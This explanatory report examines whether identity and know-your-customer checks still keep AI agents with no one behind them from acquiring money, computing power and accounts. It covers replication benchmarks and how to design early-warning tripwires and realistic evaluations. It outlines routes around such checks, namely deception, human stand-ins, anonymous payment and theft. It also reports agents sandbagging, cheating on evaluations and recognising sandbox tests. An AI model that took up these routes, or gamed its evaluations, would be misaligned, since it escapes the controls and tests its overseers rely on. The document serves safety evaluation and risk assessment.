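# Early signs that identity checks no longer stop AI agents from acquiring money, computing power and accounts

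## What does identity verification stop an AI agent from doing?

Identity verification is any step where a service asks customers to prove who they are before it opens an account or releases a resource. The law requires banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and similar firms to do this, and their checks are called know-your-customer, or KYC, checks. Email providers, phone companies and firms that rent out computers run their own checks, mostly lighter ones, to prevent fraud and unpaid bills. The people who wrote these procedures assumed that the applicant would be a human or a firm run by humans.

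People who assess AI risk have come to rely on these same identity checks to limit what AI agents can do. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can carry out complex tasks adaptively, use tools and act on its surroundings in pursuit of goals, with little or no human oversight. Such an agent normally has a principal, the person or firm it acts for and who is legally responsible for it. The worrying case is an agent without a principal, for example because it escaped its developer's control or because somebody stole its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and set it running. A common assumption is that such an agent would not get far, because a bank, an exchange or a cloud provider would eventually ask for proof of identity.

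### What an agent with nobody behind it would need

Every running copy of a large model occupies specialised chips, and somebody pays for them by the hour. Once the developer stops paying, the agent has to find the money or the machines elsewhere. The evaluation group METR set out the requirements early on. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, listed four things that an agent would have to do by itself:

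- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime
- turn money or other resources into more computing power
- install its weights and supporting software on new systems, and improve them
- recognise when a strategy is failing and try another

Kinniment and colleagues called the whole cluster "autonomous replication and adaptation". Autonomous replication, the narrower term, means an AI system copying itself onto computers it controls and keeping the copies running without human help. Resource acquisition, which covers the first two items on the list, means an agent obtaining money, computing power or accounts that it can use for its own purposes. The researchers deliberately left the theft of weights out of their threshold so that a judgement about risk would still hold if the weights had already leaked.

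An agent would meet identity checks when it opens accounts and arranges payments. To earn money by freelancing, it needs an email address, an account on a platform and somewhere to receive its pay. To rent a server, it needs an account with a provider and a payment method the provider accepts, and both must keep working month after month for it to keep the server. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists passing know-your-customer (KYC) checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider among the skills that the institute's self-replication tests measure. It adds that the tests are simplified versions of the real actions.

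In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues reported that their agents often failed to open accounts even with email providers, the first step in this chain. For most tasks the testers therefore supplied the credentials, including an Amazon cloud account for tasks that involved servers, an account for placing phone calls by software, and an email account and debit card for a phishing exercise. They also wanted to measure each ability separately. As a result, these early results mostly show what an agent could do after someone else had created the accounts it needed.

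### The levels of checking

Services differ a great deal in the checks they require, which the table lists from weakest to strongest. The resources each check protects vary by country and provider, so the last column gives typical cases.

| Check | What the applicant must have | Resources typically behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Email or phone confirmation | Control of a mailbox or a number | Social media and forum accounts, free tiers of online software |
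| Test for bots | A skill that simple software lacks | The same accounts, at sign-up or after unusual activity |
| Payment card | A working card | Rented servers, paid access to AI models, calling and messaging services |
| Identity document with selfie | A genuine document and a matching face | Bank and exchange accounts, payouts from some freelance platforms |
| Liveness check | A live person in front of the camera | The same accounts, where the customer applies remotely |
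| Verification of a company and its owners | A registered company and identifiable people who own or control it | Business bank accounts, accounts for taking card payments |

The two weakest checks establish very little about identity. A confirmation code proves that the applicant can read a certain mailbox. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) for federal agencies and the firms that verify people for them. The standard puts this kind of sign-up under "no identity proofing" because nothing ties the applicant to a specific person. At higher levels, NIST accepts confirmation codes only if they go to an address that the verifier has validated and linked to the applicant's evidence of identity.

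CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to detect bots, separate people from software by what each can do, and AI abilities change from one model to the next. During the METR tests, a human overseer ended one browsing session when a CAPTCHA appeared, and the agent tried other approaches but did not complete the task. By 2026 some researchers were designing tests to identify AI agents instead of people. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) proposes that a website generate a short written report and ask a question about it, on the assumption that language models will answer reliably and rule-based programs will not. A site using this test could tell agents from simpler bots but still would not know who was responsible for either.

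A cloud provider that checks a customer by charging a card relies on the bank that issued the card to have established who the customer is, rather than establishing this itself. The bank had a legal duty to check.

The NIST scheme requires stronger checks at each level. IAL1 requires one piece of evidence and a government identifier that the verifier compares with an authoritative or credible source; automated face matching is optional. IAL2 requires more or better evidence, such as two strong documents or one whose contents the verifier can confirm cryptographically. Liveness testing usually happens in the same session as the selfie, and NIST requires spoof detection when a reviewer compares the face and portrait later. IAL3 is stricter than any check in the table, and few online services require it, because the applicant must meet a trained official in person and give at least one biometric,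 such as a fingerprint.

NIST's guidelines do not cover company verification and use "person" to mean natural persons only. Broadly, a bank verifies a company by asking for its registration papers and who owns or controls it, then running personal checks on those people. An agent therefore could not avoid the need for a human by registering a company.

The law treats money and computing power differently. International standards against money laundering oblige financial institutions to verify their customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argued that compute providers, the firms that rent out computing power, should play a similar role. It described how the United States had begun to require identification of foreign customers under an executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The paper also observed that providers hold at least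 billing information, which could support identity verification. The strongest identity check between an agent and a rented server may well be the one a bank carried out when it issued the payment card, and that check applies only if the provider requires a card.

### Why evaluators treat the check as a bottleneck

Most obstacles to replication are matters of skill. An agent that cannot configure a server this year may be able to next year, so an assessor who relies on that failure has to keep testing. Identity checks seem different because they require a legal identity and a body, which a model cannot gain by reasoning better.

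NIST describes identity proofing as establishing a relationship between the user of an online service and a real-life person. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of AI agents in commerce, says that know-your-customer (KYC) rules assume human account holders and that no jurisdiction licenses AI agents as financial institutions. It leaves open whether the "customer" behind an agent's wallet is the firm that deployed the agent or the firm that made the model. Hervé Tourpe and a colleague at the International Monetary Fund similarly write that KYC and multifactor authentication assume a human user who explicitly approves transactions, according to a summary of their report in Biometric Update's *Agentic AI pushes financial sector toward continuous identity*. An agent with no person or company it acts for therefore cannot pass these checks honestly. Bengio and colleagues give identity checks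 for access to cloud computing as an example of a key step in replication that models could not reliably complete, but the test results they show beside the claim come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, models from early 2025 or earlier.

A remote identity check examines images and data that normally come from someone with a legal identity and a body, but it examines neither directly. Whether software can pass depends on how well it can produce acceptable images and data. NIST requires an in-person session only at Identity Assurance Level 3 (IAL3); at IAL1 and IAL2, the verifier may do everything remotely. NIST presents IAL1 as a way to limit highly scalable attacks such as automated enrolment, and IAL2 as a way to limit targeted attacks and protect against basic falsification of evidence, but it does not claim that either level rules these out. Identity verification is therefore a firm barrier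 where applicants must appear in person, but whether it stops AI agents from applying remotely is an empirical question whose answer can change. This makes it an uncertain basis for an inability argument, the part of a safety case which holds that a system cannot cause a given harm because it fails at a necessary step.

### Four ways the check can stop mattering

An agent can get money, a server or an account in four ways. Each calls for different evidence, and a stronger identity check helps against only some of them.

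In the **deception** route, the agent applies by itself and the service accepts false or stolen details as genuine. This is an unbacked account opening, meaning that the agent obtains an account with no consenting, verified person or firm behind it. Better document and liveness checks directly address this route.

A **stand-in** is a person who passes the check for the agent, whether for pay, out of sympathy or because the agent has misled them. Kinniment and colleagues expected that an agent might delegate one of their test tasks, counting the dogs in a picture, to humans. They also listed paying people to commit crimes among the harms that many copies of an agent could do at scale. A stand-in has a real document and a living face, so even a perfect liveness check would let the application through. If the person lends only their face and papers, and the agent then uses the account for its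 own ends, the account counts as unbacked, because the agent is not acting on that person's behalf. If the person knowingly directs the agent and answers for it, the agent has a principal, perhaps a malicious one, whom the police can identify.

In **delegation**, a service knowingly accepts an agent that acts for a verified principal. In a delegated account opening, the agent opens an account in the name of a real, consenting principal who has been verified. The identity check still works here, and firms are building products around it. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) describes a business account from the payments company Ant International that agents can use to move money under set permissions. In January 2026, the verification vendor Sumsub launched a tool that links automated activity to a verified human and can require a liveness test in high-risk cases,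 according to PYMNTS's *Sumsub Adds AI Agent Verification to Know Your Agent Framework* (2026), which cites the company's announcement.

The proposed rules for this route are called "Know Your Agent". In the version in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a firm asks who operates the agent, which legal person is ultimately behind it, what it can do, and what evidence links each action to an instruction. The principal remains legally accountable throughout. *SoK* proposes that the deployer complete the KYC check when the agent goes into service and bind its own legal identity to the agent's identifier. In a survey by the identity vendor Signicat, reported in Biometric Update's *AI agents may shift where consumers abandon bank onboarding*, 79 percent of providers said they were prepared for applications that an AI initiates, but only 6 percent of consumers would let an AI open a savings account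 from start to finish.

Delegation also matters to a risk assessment because an agent with working access to a verified account may not face another identity check for a long time. If the principal loses control of the agent or stops paying attention, the account stays open until somebody notices. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* calls for continuous monitoring partly because agents may update themselves, change tools or switch to another model after the first check.

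With **unchecked supply**, the agent gets what it needs from sources that don't check identity. One of METR's twelve tasks in 2023 was to set up a Bitcoin wallet ready to send and receive payments. A person or a program can create such a wallet with software alone, without opening an account, which makes Bitcoin a no-identity payment rail, a way to pay without proving who you are. Theft also belongs in this category, since an agent that breaks into a server skips the sign-up process. Stricter checks at banks don't block this route and could make it more attractive.

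### The hypothesis to track

"Identity checks no longer work" is too vague to be true or false. A version that evidence could settle runs as follows: *mainstream identity checks stop fewer than half of a capable agent's unbacked attempts to obtain an account.*

Mainstream checks here are those that a licensed bank or exchange, or a large cloud provider, applies to an ordinary new customer. A capable agent is one built on a leading model with good tools and with its refusals overridden. Kinniment and colleagues also overrode refusals, because they were measuring ability rather than inclination. An attempt counts as stopped if the provider rejects the application or freezes the account before the agent uses it. Success by deception and success through a human stand-in both count against the check, but evaluators should record them separately because the second depends heavily on whether the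 test allows the agent to recruit people.

The count excludes delegated openings, no matter how many banks come to offer them. It also excludes unchecked supply, so the hypothesis can be false even if an agent can still pay for its servers. Banks might turn away nearly every unbacked application while the agent pays by a route where no one asks for a name. Anyone who wants to know whether an agent would really be stopped has to examine that route too.

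The figure of one half is a convention marking the point at which the check no longer usually stops the agent. An agent could do a good deal of harm well before that point, because it needs only a few accounts and can apply many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Over fifty attempts, a check that stops 95 percent of them would let an agent through at least once with a probability of about 92 percent, and a check that stops 99 percent would do so with a probability of about 39 percent. Providers look for repeated faces, documents and devices, so real attempts are not independent and the true chances should be lower. How much lower depends on how well providers link applications, which a test of single attempts does not measure.

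## What makes an observation a useful early sign?

Nobody can observe directly whether mainstream identity checks stop fewer than half of a capable agent's unbacked attempts. Assessors have to judge from test results, incident reports and prices, which vary in strength as evidence and sometimes come too late to help. They need leading indicators, observations that tend to appear before the change they signal, early enough to act on. A lagging indicator appears during or after the change. For example, a count of thousands of accounts that agents had already opened with nobody behind them might be accurate, but it would come too late to serve as a warning.

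*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) makes a similar distinction in Dutch flood planning. "Environment" signposts track outside conditions, such as sea-level rise, while "performance" signposts, such as flood damage, track whether a plan still meets its goals. Sea level is closer to the cause of the problem and often gives a clearer signal sooner. Flood damage also depends on other things, such as economic development, but it may persuade officials more easily because it is the harm they have to prevent. For identity checks, an agent's score on a realistic test is more like sea level, and a bank's fraud losses are more like flood damage.

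A sign's usefulness depends on how strongly it distinguishes a true hypothesis from a false one, how long before the change it appears, and how reliably and often somebody can observe it.

### How strongly the sign discriminates

An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. Bayes' rule gives the effect on an estimate:

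odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The odds of the hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. An assessor who gives the hypothesis a 20 percent chance starts with odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25.

Suppose an agent passes a simplified check that evaluators built for a test. The assessor gives this a probability of 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.6 if it is false. The ratio is 1.5, so the odds rise to 0.375 and the estimate to about 27 percent. A pass on a production-grade check, the kind a bank runs on real applicants, might have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05. That ratio is 10, which would raise the same starting odds to 2.5 and the estimate to about 71 percent. These numbers and all those in the table are illustrative. The table also shows how a failure would change the estimate.

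| Observation | Probability if true | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio | New estimate, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes simplified check | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Fails simplified check | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Passes production-grade check | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 71% |
| Fails production-grade check | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 12% |

Failing the easy test lowers the estimate more than failing the hard test does, because an agent that could beat real checks would rarely fail the easy one. But passing the easy test is very weak evidence for the hypothesis, and it becomes weaker as models improve. If agents came to pass the test with probability 0.99 when the hypothesis is true and 0.95 when it is false, a pass would raise the estimate only from 20 percent to about 21.

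The 71 percent depends heavily on the figure of 0.05, which assumes that a check that still works stops 95 percent of attempts. But the hypothesis would also be false if the check stopped only 70 percent. A pass would then have a probability of 0.3, the ratio would fall below 2, and the estimate would reach only about 29 percent. A single pass can distinguish a broken check from a very good one, but evaluators need a success rate over many attempts to distinguish it from a mediocre one.

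Teams that test whether AI agents can get past identity checks need to publish the number of attempts. One success in fifty attempts is weak evidence that a check no longer works, since a check that stops 95 percent of attempts would probably let at least one through.

### How much warning it gives

Lead time is the time between the sign and the change, minus the time people need to confirm the sign and respond. A sign can come well before the change and still have no lead time if the response is slow. Haasnoot and colleagues use "lead time" to mean the time needed to prepare and carry out an action, which is part of what this definition subtracts.

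Rapid progress in capabilities can also use up the lead time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the sign is a 10 percent success rate against production-grade checks and the change it warns of is a 50 percent rate. Evaluators take two months to confirm the result, and the response takes another six. If the success rate doubles every seven months, the rise from 10 to 50 percent takes about 16 months, which leaves a lead time of about eight months. If it doubles every three months, the rise takes only about seven months, and the response is completed about a month too late.

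Evaluators could lower the threshold to 5 percent. In the fast case, this adds one doubling, or three months, which turns a one-month shortfall into a two-month lead time. It also causes more false alarms, since a few lucky passes in a small test can produce a 5 percent rate. If evaluators run the test only every six months, the success rate may cross the threshold just after one round and go unnoticed until the next, a delay longer than the two-month lead time.

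*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that the research institute RAND developed for the US Army, which includes a procedure for deciding whether to wait for a warning sign. Planners first ask whether they will get any warning that an assumption is failing. If they expect one, they ask whether it will come early enough for their response to take effect. If they don't, they ask whether a response could still work quickly once the assumption has clearly failed. If the answer to the relevant follow-up question is yes, they can wait. Otherwise, they should consider acting now. Applied to identity checks, this suggests that an assessor who expects AI agents' capabilities to grow faster than the response can take effect shouldn't wait for the sign before relying less on the check.

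### How reliably and how often somebody can observe it

Haasnoot and colleagues call a signpost reliable if it is unlikely to give a false alarm or miss a real change. They also want it to be affordable to measure and convincing to the officials who must act. An outside assessor cannot use a sign that only a bank can see, such as a rise in suspicious applications that its staff rejected, until the bank shares it.

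Rare events make poor early signs, even when they are dramatic, because a trend takes years to show. One signpost for the Delta Programme, the Dutch government's plan for adapting to climate change, is how often the country's storm surge barriers close. Haasnoot and colleagues list alarms for closing a barrier as a supplementary signpost, because alarms are more frequent and likely to give an earlier signal. The equivalent for identity checks would be near misses, such as an agent's application that passes most of a provider's steps but fails the last one. Evaluators miss these if they record only whether the agent got the account.

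### From shutdown switch to promised response

A tripwire is a leading indicator with a threshold fixed in advance and a promised response if it is crossed. The word had a narrower meaning in earlier writing on AI safety. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) discussed how to confine an artificial general intelligence, a system that performs about as well as a human at most cognitive tasks, while researchers test it. There, a tripwire monitors the running system and shuts it down if it detects an anomaly that suggests a malfunction or danger. Such anomalies could include signs that the system has modified itself or is planning to deceive its developers. They traced the suggestion to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

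This kind of tripwire triggers a response automatically, without waiting for anyone to approve it. Babcock and colleagues still thought the system might try to get around its tripwires, so they wanted its containment to hide the tripwires' details from it. They also thought developers might ignore or disable a tripwire that seemed to give false alarms.

By 2024 the word was also used in policy. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) uses it for a capability that a model should not have unless the developer has certain protections in place. If a model has the capability and the protections are not ready, the developer must delay deployment or further development. Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had helped develop the idea with METR in 2023. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the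 companies whose policies he discusses.

His example is a model whose advice could give someone without expertise a substantial chance of producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The developer could deploy such a model only where determined users would reliably fail to get that advice, and could store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. These limits take effect only if people run the tests, interpret the results and accept the drawbacks of acting on them. The example doesn't show whether developers have done so.

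Karnofsky ranks the possible tests by how closely they resemble the feared act. The ideal experiment would give novices the model and ask them to make the weapon, which is out of the question. Laboratory tasks with harmless substitutes are the next closest, but they are slow and expensive. Evaluators can also have a human expert play the part of the model to learn which steps are hardest, then turn those steps into quicker tests. Simple question sets, the most common kind of test at the time, resemble the act least. Because they are easier than the real task, he suggests leaving a buffer, so that the promised measures start when tests show the capability is near, before it is clearly present. Like the lower threshold in the example above, a buffer gives lead time.

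A few months later, in a second paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed limit evals, the hardest tests of a capability that evaluators could in principle run and use within a year or so. They are meant to be about as hard as the feared act itself. In the weapons case, the model would guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Evaluators can fall back on limit evals once models pass all the easy tests. They can also use them to design cheaper tests of individual skills needed to pass the limit eval, and a model's failure on one of these is reassuring. A model that passes a limit eval may still fall short in the real world, but evaluators would have no practical way left to find out, so Karnofsky thinks developers should assume a strong possibility that it has the capability. For identity checks, a limit eval would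 have an agent apply through a real provider's ordinary sign-up process, with the provider's consent.

None of the six tripwires in the second paper covers resource acquisition. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks, and the other two concern persuasion and automated AI research. Karnofsky includes accumulating significant resources without humans in the loop in one of his four areas of risk, but the tripwire he develops in that area concerns AI research.

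Identity checks fit this scheme awkwardly, and one of his criteria suggests why. A tripwire capability should threaten very large damage even after society has had a chance to react. He says fraud might not meet this criterion, since early incidents could push banks to improve detection before the losses grew too large. An agent getting one bank account is not a catastrophe, but it matters to a replication assessment that relied on the agent being unable to get one.

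### Tying each sign to an assumption

Military and corporate planners had watched their assumptions this way for some time. The RAND method starts from a finished plan and asks what has to be true for the plan to work. Dewar and colleagues define a signpost as an event or threshold that clearly indicates a change in how vulnerable one of those assumptions is. Dewar's later book on the method, *Assumption-Based Planning*, recommends watching assumptions that are both "load-bearing", meaning that the plan depends heavily on them, and vulnerable to events. His simplest example is a dinner on a restaurant patio, which assumes good weather. A morning forecast of rain is a signpost that leaves time to move the dinner indoors.

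Dewar and colleagues retell a larger case from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar natural gas platform in the North Atlantic. The investment depended on the assumption that gas prices would hold. European countries had informally agreed to limit the Soviet Union to 35 percent of their gas market, and if relations improved, cheap Soviet gas could push the price down sharply. Shell's planners therefore watched Soviet politics as well as prices. They listed people who might lead a reform, including Mikhail Gorbachev and an economist whom he later brought to Moscow as his chief adviser. The appointment in 1985 was an early sign that the price assumption might fail, and nobody would have thought to look for it without first writing the assumption down.

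The Army's exercises showed how hard it can be to find a clear sign. In one scenario, the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman, and Dewar and colleagues concluded that even seven UN interventions in a row would not prove the change. Planners had to judge how many supporting and opposing cases would amount to a clear sign. Clear signs were easier to find for new weapons, because armies usually demonstrate a technology before they field it and the time between the two is roughly known.

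Climate adaptation researchers later built the same idea into adaptive policy pathways, plans that set out several sequences of actions and let planners switch between them as conditions change. In *Assessing the capacity of adaptive policy pathways to adapt on time*, Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans say the monitoring system for such a plan consists of signposts and triggers. A signpost is what planners measure, such as the rate of sea-level rise, and a trigger is the value at which they take the next step. A tripwire, as used here, combines a signpost, a trigger and a commitment to respond.

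An observation is more useful as an early sign if an assessor can tell which assumption it weakens. For example, the argument that an AI agent acting on no one's behalf would not get far depends on at least two assumptions. The first is that a bank or exchange would refuse to give the agent an account. The second is that the agent could not pay for computing power without one. An agent passing a bank's production-grade identity check would undermine only the first assumption, while a cloud provider starting to accept anonymous payment would undermine only the second. An assessor who records both only as "worrying developments" will not know which part of the argument to revise.

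### What happens when people watch the measure

The main objection is that a measure tends to lose its meaning once something depends on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A developer that must delay a release if its agent passes an identity check has a reason to test the agent half-heartedly. Karnofsky notes that a model can seem to lack a capability and then show it with different prompts, further training or better tools. A model can also pass only because it has memorised similar tasks. Babcock and colleagues expected that an unsafe advanced system would have reasons to falsify tests. Providers also change their checks, so a pass against last year's version may be weak evidence about this year's, even if no one cheats.

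Dewar and colleagues anticipated deliberate deception, which armies face routinely. They advised planners to prefer signposts that are hard to misrepresent and to use several for each assumption. An account that a real provider confirms it opened for an agent is much harder to fake than a score on a developer's private test. Using several signposts helps only if they do not share a weakness. If the same developer runs five tests, for example, it may put too little effort into all of them. The rules for combining overlapping signs belong in the thresholds themselves.

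Likelihood ratios also show which results lose the most evidential value when someone games a test. If a developer would report that its agent failed an identity check whether or not the agent could pass, the report has a ratio close to 1 and should barely change anyone's estimate. A pass reported by the same developer keeps most of its evidential value, because the developer had a strong incentive to avoid that result. A company that sells identity checks may have the opposite incentive, since an alarming demonstration can help it sell a stronger product.

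Haasnoot and colleagues allow signposts and their critical values to change as new information comes in, which also helps keep a measure meaningful. But a developer could use the same freedom to raise a threshold just as its model approaches it. To prevent that, evaluators can announce any change before they run the next test and apply it only to results nobody has seen yet.

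## What would an agent have to do in an evaluation to show that it can pass identity checks?

An agent would have to obtain a working account by passing the kind of identity check that real providers run. It would have to do this often enough to rule out luck, and without help that it couldn't find outside a laboratory. The main published tests are easier than this, and they mostly measure other steps in replication.

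### Results so far

The best-known results come from RepliBench, the UK AI Security Institute's set of 20 self-replication evaluations, which includes a know-your-customer check. In December 2025 the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave scores for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60 percent.

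The 60 percent is an average over simplified tasks in four areas, not a pass rate on identity checks. The areas are obtaining model weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto new machines and keeping it running there. If the 11 tasks count equally, a model could fail one of them on every attempt and still average as much as 91 percent. The institute also keeps the details of high-risk tasks private to prevent misuse, which is sensible but makes it harder for outsiders to judge how closely a simulated check resembles a bank's.

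The UK AI Security Institute also published the highest score any model reached in each area in the third quarter of 2025: 80 percent for obtaining weights, 84 percent for obtaining computing power, 46 percent for copying the model onto new machines and 70 percent for keeping it running. The institute concluded that models were best at the early stages, which include getting money and computing power, and struggled with the later ones.

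Identity checks may still have been a significant obstacle despite the 84 percent score, because a high average for an area can hide repeated failure at one step, and a safety argument might depend on that step. In the older results from Bengio and colleagues, models also scored high on obtaining computing power, even though they could not reliably complete identity checks for cloud services.

Outside a test, an agent would also have to complete the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. If one model matched the top score in every area, and each score were its chance of completing that stage, it would complete all four about 22 percent of the time (0.80 × 0.84 × 0.46 × 0.70). This is only an illustration, because the real scores are averages over separate tasks and may come from different models. The institute judged that models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real-world conditions.

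Newer research still does not show whether agents can pass identity checks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) assessed self-replication among other risks. The models in the study included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The paper defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. An agent could meet that definition using machines it already had access to, so a success would not show that it could open an account to rent them. The UK AI Security Institute's blog lists no newer self-replication results up to late October 2026, although it lists many on cyberattacks.

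### How far the results carry over to the world

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed the quality of tests like these. They looked at 19 studies covering eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, such as strategic deception, persuasion and autonomous replication. Three of the authors independently rated each study on three kinds of validity:

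- construct validity, whether the test measures the property it claims to measure
- content validity, whether it covers the whole of that property
- external validity, whether the result would hold outside the test

Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative", the lowest grade in their scheme. They had only two studies of it. Pan and colleagues found evidence that models could replicate, but the original RepliBench paper, by Black and colleagues, suggested that models still fell short. The reviewers found both studies reasonable on construct validity but advised caution on the other two counts. No agent in either study kept replicating without human intervention through a realistic series of obstacles, such as having to acquire resources and evade detection.

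The grade "speculative" describes the evidence and does not mean that replication is improbable. One more study could change the grade, because under the reviewers' rules one weakly positive study and one weakly negative study cancel out. The reviewers' search for studies ended in August 2025, before the institute published the higher RepliBench scores, so the negative finding comes from older models. If the reviewers rated the later results, the same benchmark might count as positive evidence.

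None of the 19 studies achieved high external validity. Several of the weaknesses Uuk and colleagues looked for would also affect a test of identity checks. Evaluators might try only one model or one vendor's product. They might build a mock bank with no fraud team, or give the agent poor tools and mistake the result for a limit of the model.

The agent might also recognise that it is in a test. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute described an experiment in which it ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox (a closed environment meant to isolate software). Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. A mock bank on an evaluator's server may be just as easy to recognise. The effect on the result is hard to predict, because a model might try less hard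 in a test or be more willing to submit false details when no real bank is involved.

### A ladder of evidence

Evaluators can make a test more realistic in steps. Each step costs more and requires more cooperation, but it leaves fewer ways to explain a pass other than that the agent can get through real identity checks.

| Test | What the agent faces | What a pass shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
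| Simulated check | An imitation that the evaluators built | It can complete the steps and supply the kind of material requested | Whether a real check would accept that material |
| Commercial check in a vendor's test environment | A product that banks use, with the vendor's consent | It can satisfy that product's document and liveness tests | Whether the bank's other controls would stop it |
| Live service with consent | The full application process of a bank, exchange or cloud provider | It can obtain a usable account there | Whether other providers would accept it, and how long the account would last |

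Simulated checks are useful for finding where an agent fails because they are cheap and safe to repeat. Evaluators can record whether it understood the form, kept its details consistent across pages and responded sensibly to a request for more information. If it cannot do these things, a test against a commercial product would probably add little. Evaluators can treat a pass mainly as a reason to run a harder test.

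When evaluators use a commercial product, they have not written the software that accepts or rejects applicants, but they still have to confirm what they are testing. Some vendors' test environments return preset answers so that customers can check their own software, and a pass there would not show that the agent can pass a real identity check. The vendor would need to run the same version that it sells, with settings that a real bank uses, and tell the evaluators about any steps it has switched off.

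Vendors' products vary in quality, so an agent might pass simply because the product was weak. Independent standards can help set a minimum. ISO/IEC 30107-3 (second edition, 2023) covers how to test and report on defences against presentation attacks, in which someone shows the camera a false face such as a photograph or a mask. CEN/TS 18099, a European technical specification from 2024, covers injection attacks, in which false images enter the system by bypassing the camera. An evaluator could require recent reports of independent laboratory tests under both standards before calling a check production-grade.

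A laboratory report would not be enough by itself, because ISO/IEC 30107-3 explains how to measure errors but does not set a pass mark. Evaluators would have to read the results and choose a pass mark themselves. They would need to know the share of attacks that the product wrongly accepts and the share of genuine people it wrongly rejects, because a product could stop every agent by rejecting everyone. The two documents are about biometric defences, so they don't establish whether a product can recognise a forged passport or verify the owners of a company.

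For the same reason, it would help to have a control group of volunteers with genuine documents apply through the same check under the same conditions. If a fifth of them fail, some of the agent's failures probably have nothing to do with its being an agent. The success rate of human fraudsters, where anyone has measured it, would be another useful comparison.

A live test also covers the checks beyond the document and the selfie. Staff may review a doubtful application by hand, and the provider may compare it with earlier ones or freeze the account a few days later. Because a freeze can still stop the attempt, evaluators cannot end the test when the welcome email arrives. They need to agree on a waiting period and a harmless use of the account, such as a small transfer between two test accounts. The provider's management would know about the test, but its reviewers should not, because staff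 who expect a false applicant will look harder than usual.

If an agent opened an account outside an evaluation, that would show that a real provider had accepted its application. It would be much weaker evidence of the success rate, because the number of earlier failed applications might be unknown.

### What to record

An evaluation should at least record separately the accounts the agent used, the applications the service rejected, the applications the agent failed to finish, and the runs in which it refused to try. A count of accounts opened would leave out much of this information.

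Refusals can badly distort the result. Suppose an evaluator reports no passes in 30 runs, but the model refused the task in 20 of them. Only the other ten runs are evidence about its ability. The 20 refusals may be good news about how the model behaves as its developer released it, but they are little evidence about a copy whose new operator has removed its training to refuse. The UK AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques can remove this training cheaply when the weights are available. It also found universal jailbreaks, methods that overcome safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every closed model it tested. An evaluator who counts refusals as failures to argue that a model lacks the ability is therefore assuming that the safeguards will hold.

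A model can also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment. The UK AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests and found no case of a model reasoning openly about underperforming, though a few models noticed the evaluation and acted differently. The institute says its monitors might miss some sandbagging. If an agent abandons a form that it completed easily the day before, the evaluator should treat that run as unexplained.

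False passes are also possible. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of 50 banking tasks, found across over 1,600 attempts that models frequently reached accepted decisions without completing the required work. They also made payments without matching approval. The UK AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities. In a simulated identity check, an agent might bypass the identity question by exploiting a fault in the evaluators' software. Evaluators should score that separately, because it may show a worrying skill at breaking into systems but doesn't show whether the check can tell a false applicant from a real one.

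Evaluators have to keep a full record of each run to sort out such cases. *SoK* recommends logging an agent's reasoning as well as its transactions, so that it is clear who is liable when something goes wrong. The same log would help a reviewer see whether an agent misunderstood a request, refused it or found a way around it.

Evaluators should record human help separately, including any phone number, payment card or mailbox they supply and any hints they give during the run. If the test allows the agent to recruit someone to complete an identity check for it, a colleague may have to play that person, because it would be wrong to involve an unsuspecting stranger. Evaluators can then see whether the agent thinks to ask and gives usable instructions, but not how many strangers would agree.

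An agent's result in an evaluation can depend on how much computing power it may use and on the software around the model. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that raising the limit on computing power changed agents' measured capability and how fast the frontier appeared to move. In one set of cyber tasks, the institute worked on an agent's instructions and tools for two weeks, and its performance rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The best version also needed only about 13 percent as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes, to reach a 25 percent success rate. Evaluators who report that an agent "cannot" pass an identity check should therefore state how much computing power and development work went into the attempt.

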